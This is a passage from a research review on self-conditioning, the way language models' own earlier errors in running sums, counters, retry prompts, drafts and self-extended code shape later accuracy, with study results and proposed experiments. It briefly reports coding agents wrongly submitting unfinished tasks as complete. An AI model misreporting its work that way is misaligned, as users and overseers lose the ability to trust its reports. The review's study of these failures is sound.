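Obstruction is harder to rule out. If the last total in the history is wrong, a model that adds the next number correctly still gives a wrong total. The paper's definition of turn accuracy should prevent this problem, because it scores the change from one total to the next, whether or not the earlier total was right. But Sinha and colleagues also found that thinking models did not refer back to their earlier answers, which suggests that they worked out the whole sum again. After a wrong total, such a model would return to the true one, and the definition would count that change as an error.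 Yet the thinking models' scores stayed stable, so it is unclear from the definition how the experiment scored these answers. If only the true total counted as correct, part of the effect in the other models came from old errors carried forward, not new ones.

If the scoring worked as defined, template copying explains this result less well than it explains most of the results with code. A wrong total from turn 40 doesn't help answer turn 100, because the words and the total have changed. Sinha and colleagues describe the result as a drift toward "a personality that makes errors", which is close to competence inference. A simpler possible explanation is that earlier correct turns act as worked examples of the task and wrong turns make those examples less consistent, so the model may follow the rule less reliably without estimating anybody's ability.

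### Size, thinking and shorter histories

Length reduced accuracy less in larger models. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. Their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history increased, so size alone did not remove self-conditioning. According to one of the paper's captions, size increases the effect. This claim needs the same caution as the growing gap in the Codex experiment, because a model that starts near 100% has more accuracy to lose.

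Reasoning before answering made a much bigger difference. When Qwen3 models did this, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasoned afresh at each turn.

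Merely asking a model to reason step by step did not have the same effect. Gemma3 models stopped reasoning after a few turns unless their earlier reasoning stayed in the history. When Sinha and colleagues supplied artificial reasoning that contained errors, accuracy still fell as the error rate rose.

The researchers also told models to check their previous total in every turn and recalculate it if necessary. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely benefited, and some of their errors came from the checking itself.

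Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for longer when it could see only its most recent turns, and the fewer turns it saw, the better it did. Limiting the history both removes old errors and shortens the context, so it's unclear which of the two helped. It also suits this task unusually well, because the model needs only the last total from earlier turns, whereas an agent that can no longer see why it changed a file may undo the change.

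Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect outside arithmetic, in annotated records of failed agents. They estimate that the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes, a pattern that resembled self-conditioning, in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). This is weak evidence. An agent may repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to do, and the estimate includes no successful runs for comparison.

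### A wrong counter that the model never corrected

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, used a task in which different kinds of error can be scored separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, processed a list of 400 records. For each record, it had to write a counter that went up by one, copy a code, add two numbers and copy another short string. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's answers stayed in its history.

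The counter made no errors in 8,000 steps on either of the two computers that Serval used. Errors in recognising duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of the task to 1.1% in the second. Some of the repeats in the second half were up to 300 steps apart, which made them harder to spot. At the shorter distances that occurred in both halves, the model missed no larger a share of repeats in the second half than in the first, so the rise may not be due to self-conditioning.

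In an additional, exploratory analysis, Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind in the run. Duplicate errors still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385 on one machine and from 2 in 2,612 to 5 in 414 on the other. Self-conditioning can't have caused that rise, because the history contained no errors. The numbers are small, but they are a reason not to assume that a feedback loop causes every late decline.

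Serval also planted an error directly, adding 10 to the counter in one of the model's past answers around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message included the true value, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

This confirms that the model relied on its own earlier output, but the effect differs from the one in the running-sum experiment. Each later line was wrong only because the model had correctly added one to a wrong number, so a single error persisted without making the model any worse at counting. In code, an agent might similarly keep using a wrong constant it defined earlier while writing everything else correctly.

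Irrelevant text also caused failures. When Serval put a block of it before every record, the counter failed in all 20 runs on both machines. In a shorter version with 200 records, it failed in 15 of 20 runs, but in none when an exact reminder of the count followed each block. When a single reminder was given after the first error, only 4 of the 15 runs that received it clearly recovered and stayed correct to the end.

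The reminders came from the experimenter, who knew the right answer. A coding agent usually has no such source, although a test suite can sometimes serve as one. The study also covers one small family of models without thinking. Serval did not vary the overall share of errors in the history, so the study does not repeat the running-sum experiment.

### Failed programs left in the prompt

When a program fails its tests, many coding tools show the model its failed attempt and ask for a correction. A tool could instead have the model start again from the original task, without the failed attempt. Comparing these approaches can test whether seeing its own faulty code makes the model's next attempt worse.

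*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) helped establish the practice of comparing repair with using the same compute to sample more programs from scratch. In its experiments, a model writes several programs, then feedback on each failure, then several repairs for each piece of feedback. Repair was often no better than sampling new programs.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, isolated the effect of the failed program itself. He tested three small Qwen2.5-Coder models on 378 short Python tasks and allowed up to eight retries when the first attempt failed. The retry prompt had four versions: the original task alone; the task with the model's failed program and a notice that it was wrong; the same with details of a failed test; and a version that also required the model to explain the failure before trying again. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved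 by the end.

| Model size | First attempt | Fresh start | Failed program and notice | With test details | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

The two smaller models scored 6 to 7 percentage points lower when they saw the failed program than when they started fresh. For the largest model, the differences were too small to be statistically significant. All the conditions began with the same failures on the same tasks, so harder tasks can't explain the lower scores. The failed code also didn't block a correct solution, because the model wrote a whole new program each time and could have abandoned the old one.

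When the model could see its previous attempt, between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% after a fresh start. Verma calls this anchoring. It is closer to template copying than to a growing tendency to make new mistakes, since the model mostly repeated its earlier mistake.

He also checked whether extra code in the prompt was harmful in itself by adding two correct solutions to other tasks, and found no measurable effect. This makes context length an unlikely cause, but unlike a failed attempt, the added code was correct and solved a different problem. It would have been useful to also test a failed attempt at the same task by another model. If that did as much harm, it wouldn't matter which model had made the mistake.

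Verma found that the harm was smaller for models with better first attempts, with a correlation of 0.96 across six configurations. Part of this correlation comes from how the harm is measured, because a model that solves more tasks on its first attempt has fewer left where the retry method can matter. Dividing the loss by the share of tasks that failed at first gives 14% to 18% for the four configurations with up to 3 billion parameters, 11% for DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion and 7% for Qwen with 7 billion. The larger models still lost less, but the trend is much less regular.

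Stronger models may benefit from seeing their failed programs. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), having a model repair its failed program worked at least as well on HumanEval as independent attempts for three of four models, and worse only for the model with 8 billion parameters. However, the repair attempts always used the most probable tokens, while the independent attempts used a temperature of 0.8, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the failed code.

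### When starting again helps

Repair attempts usually become less productive. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured this for 18 models on HumanEval and report that most lost 60% to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. They describe the decline with the curve

$$E(t) = E_0e^{-\lambda t},$$

where E(t) is the effectiveness of attempt t and a larger λ means a faster decline.

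The repair rate would decline even if the context did no harm, because the easy bugs get fixed first. As an invented example, suppose a model has 100 failed programs. On each attempt, it has a 50% chance of repairing any given program in one half and a 5% chance in the other. It would repair 27.5% of the programs on the first attempt but only about 15% of those remaining on the third, even though its debugging ability had not changed.

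A further test by Adnan and Kuhn avoids this problem. They gave nine models six attempts per task and, at a point chosen from the fitted curve, deleted the conversation and started again from the task description. Seven of the nine models solved more tasks with an early restart than with continuous debugging, and all nine did with a later restart. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gained the most, from 72.6% to 82.3% of tasks solved with the early restart.

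Several of the other gains are only one or two of the 164 problems, and the restart points were chosen using results on the same benchmark. Restarting also shortens the context, so the test doesn't prove that the errors were the harmful part. Still, the method requires nothing extra and seems worth using for short programs.

On larger tasks, a complete restart throws away useful work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) studied agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems reported in open-source projects. When a run seemed likely to fail, the system stopped it and started a new one without the old conversation. Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% of tasks without restarts and 66.8% with them. When the new run had access to the old code changes, marked as optional and unverified, it solved 71.8%.

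The agent's own faulty code was therefore useful on balance, at least when the agent could choose to use or ignore it. The complete restart brought almost no gain, which could mean that the old conversation did little harm or that losing partial progress cancelled the benefit of deleting the conversation.

*SWE-Residual* (2026) could support a more direct experiment. It contains 198 states that agents left behind when they wrongly submitted a task as complete. In one of its two collections, just over half of the states fail only one to three tests. Running the same agent on the same task from the failed state and from the original files would show whether the earlier agent's work helps or hurts. It may well help when so few tests still fail.

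A retry prompt may also help for reasons that have little to do with the failure it describes. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) tested programs that control robots. First-attempt success rose from 19.3% to 36.9% when the model was given the complete retry prompt before any attempt had been made, including its general guidance and a header stating that "attempt 0 failed". The prompt changed several things at once, but any harm from the false report of failure was evidently smaller than the benefit of the guidance.

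Records of longer runs are harder to interpret. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), further repairs rarely helped once an agent had settled on a wrong diagnosis, and successful recoveries were much shorter than failed ones. But a short recovery may mean that the problem was easy. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) shows that such comparisons can mislead. Failed runs appeared longer than successful ones across all tasks, but they were shorter when the comparison was between agents working on the same task.

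Models now get stuck repeating unsuccessful edits less often than they used to. *RepoLaunch* (2026) reports that this happened in 23.4% of GPT-4's failed runs in an earlier study, compared with less than 4% for recent models.

### Thinking models and wrong drafts

The running-sum result suggests that thinking protects a model from its earlier errors, but Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found limits to this protection in *Contextual Drag*. They gave 11 thinking models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each one before writing their own. The wrong solutions came from a small group of models, so a model did not necessarily see its own work.

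One of Cheng and colleagues' eight tests is about code. It uses 211 fairly hard problems from CRUXEval-I, in which a model sees a short function and an output and has to find an input that produces that output. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.2 | 81.0 | 77.9 |
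| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.3 | 42.4 | 40.5 |
| Nemotron-32B | 77.1 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.8 | 54.9 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.5 | 40.1 | 36.2 |

The problems were the same in every column, and the model did not have to build on the draft. Context length was less well controlled, because no condition added irrelevant text as long as the draft. Correct drafts generally improved the results, but they also contained the answer.

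Better evidence that the content of the draft matters comes from a number puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Cheng and colleagues represented each solution as a tree of operations and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written with the wrong draft were more similar to it than solutions written without it were, so the models had reused some of its structure.

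Telling the model that the draft was wrong did not restore its accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B did much worse than with no draft even when it had correctly judged the draft wrong, whereas the Nemotron models partly or fully recovered. The ability to recognise a mistake therefore seems to be separate from the ability to avoid being influenced by it.

When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own previous solution, its accuracy gradually declined over the rounds, while a majority vote among independent answers improved. This is the clearest case of a thinking model getting worse by rereading its own work, but Cheng and colleagues chose a model that wrong drafts affected especially badly. GPT-5 and the Gemini models, which they tested only on competition mathematics, usually lost a few points or nothing.

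Cleaning up the draft helped in part. On CRUXEval-I, Qwen3-32B scored 65.4% when it rewrote the draft before using it and 62.9% when it kept only the steps it selected as useful. Both scores were well below the 75.8% it reached without a draft. Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again whenever it found an error. After this training, its accuracy following a wrong draft rose on all four mathematics tests, but it made less use of correct drafts.

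### Repeated revision and security

Developers often ask a model to improve the same program several times. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) followed programs through ten rounds of revision and found that vulnerabilities accumulated faster in later rounds. This happened even with prompts to improve security, because the model often fixed obvious flaws while adding subtler ones. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) examined 96 series of revisions by GPT-4o and found that security got worse in 28.6% of cases with explicit instructions to make the code more secure.

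Some flaws would accumulate even if earlier ones had no influence. If each revision had a 5% chance of adding a flaw that nobody removed, about 40% of programs would have at least one after ten rounds (these figures are also invented). The higher rate in later rounds is stronger evidence of such influence, but the programs were also becoming more complex, and complexity correlated with the number of vulnerabilities. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* offers another explanation, that a model pursuing several aims at once gradually stops following the security requirements, for example by removing a check on user input to simplify the code.

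Neither result isolates self-conditioning. To do that, researchers could take the program after round five, repair its vulnerabilities without simplifying it, and have the model carry out round six on both the repaired and unrepaired versions. If the model added more new vulnerabilities to the unrepaired version, that would suggest the earlier flaws were the cause.

### Agents that extend their own code

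Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, tested what happens when an agent has to keep extending code it designed itself. Their benchmark has 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files, then extends it to support two other languages, search by code structure, make automatic corrections and support three more languages. At each stage, the agent receives the new requirements and its own earlier files, but not the earlier conversation.

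No agent completed a whole problem without failing a test. GPT 5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8% of stages. This strict score includes the tests from earlier stages, so one unrepaired mistake can make an agent fail every later stage. GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of stages when the tests from earlier stages were excluded.

Besides correctness, Orlanski and colleagues measured how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex, which they call structural erosion. Each function f has a mass based on its number of lines and its cyclomatic complexity (CC), a count of the separate paths through the code:

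$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}.$$

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a mass of 200 (100 lines, complexity 20) and five functions with a mass of 20 each (each 25 lines, complexity 4). Its erosion is 200/300, or 67%.

Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' runs. In one run, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly because the agent repeated nearly the same code for seven options. The share of duplicated or needlessly long code increased in 75.5% of runs.

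These are design problems, but a badly organised program can still be correct. They would also affect later work more through obstruction than through self-conditioning, because even an excellent programmer finds it harder to add a feature to a tangled function. The later stages also required larger programs, and Orlanski and colleagues did not have the agents continue from a clean reference solution for comparison, so the increase can't be attributed to the agents' earlier code.

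Erosion increased over time in 53% of the 473 open-source projects used for comparison, and the projects' average level was half that of the agents' code. The steps are not equivalent, however, because each benchmark stage adds a major feature, while a commit in a real project may change only a few lines.

Prompts that warned against bad habits produced cleaner code from the start. With one of them, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, although the share of stages it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The code usually still deteriorated at about the same pace as it did without these prompts. If messy code were the main cause of further mess, a cleaner start should have slowed the decline, so the growing requirements may explain more of it.

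Orlanski and colleagues also cite EvoClaw, another 2026 benchmark, which carries an agent's code forward through 98 milestones. Pass rates fell from 80% to 38%, but the drop alone doesn't show whether the agent was repeating its mistakes, building on broken code or facing harder tasks.

### Why thinking might work for sums but not for code

Thinking removed self-conditioning in the running-sum task, but current agents still copied security flaws from a repository in the tests by Sun and colleagues. One possible reason for the difference is that a thinking model can ignore its earlier totals and recompute the sum, because the dictionary and all the words are still in the context. It also has no reason to preserve a wrong total.

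Existing code, by contrast, may look like a convention to follow. An agent can't always tell whether a missing check is a mistake, and more reasoning could make it more likely to copy the omission if it concludes that the user wants consistency.

This hypothesis is incomplete. *Contextual Drag* found that thinking models from the same Qwen3 family did worse after seeing a failed solution to a mathematics problem, even though nobody would mistake one for a convention and the models could in principle solve the problem again. The missing factor may be how easy it is to start again. Adding a list of numbers requires no new idea, whereas solving a hard problem requires finding an approach, and the failed solution has already suggested one.

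The experiments also differ in what the model could see, and that difference alone might explain the results. The running-sum history contained only final answers, which gave the model little to copy, while a draft or a source file contains whole lines of reasoning or code.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving a thinking agent the same flawed function with project notes that describe it either as the standard pattern or as an abandoned draft that no other code uses. The new task would be either easy or hard to solve without the function. If the agent copied the flaw mainly when the notes described the function as standard, it was following an apparent convention. If it copied the flaw mainly in the hard tasks, whatever the description, it was relying on the old code for an approach.
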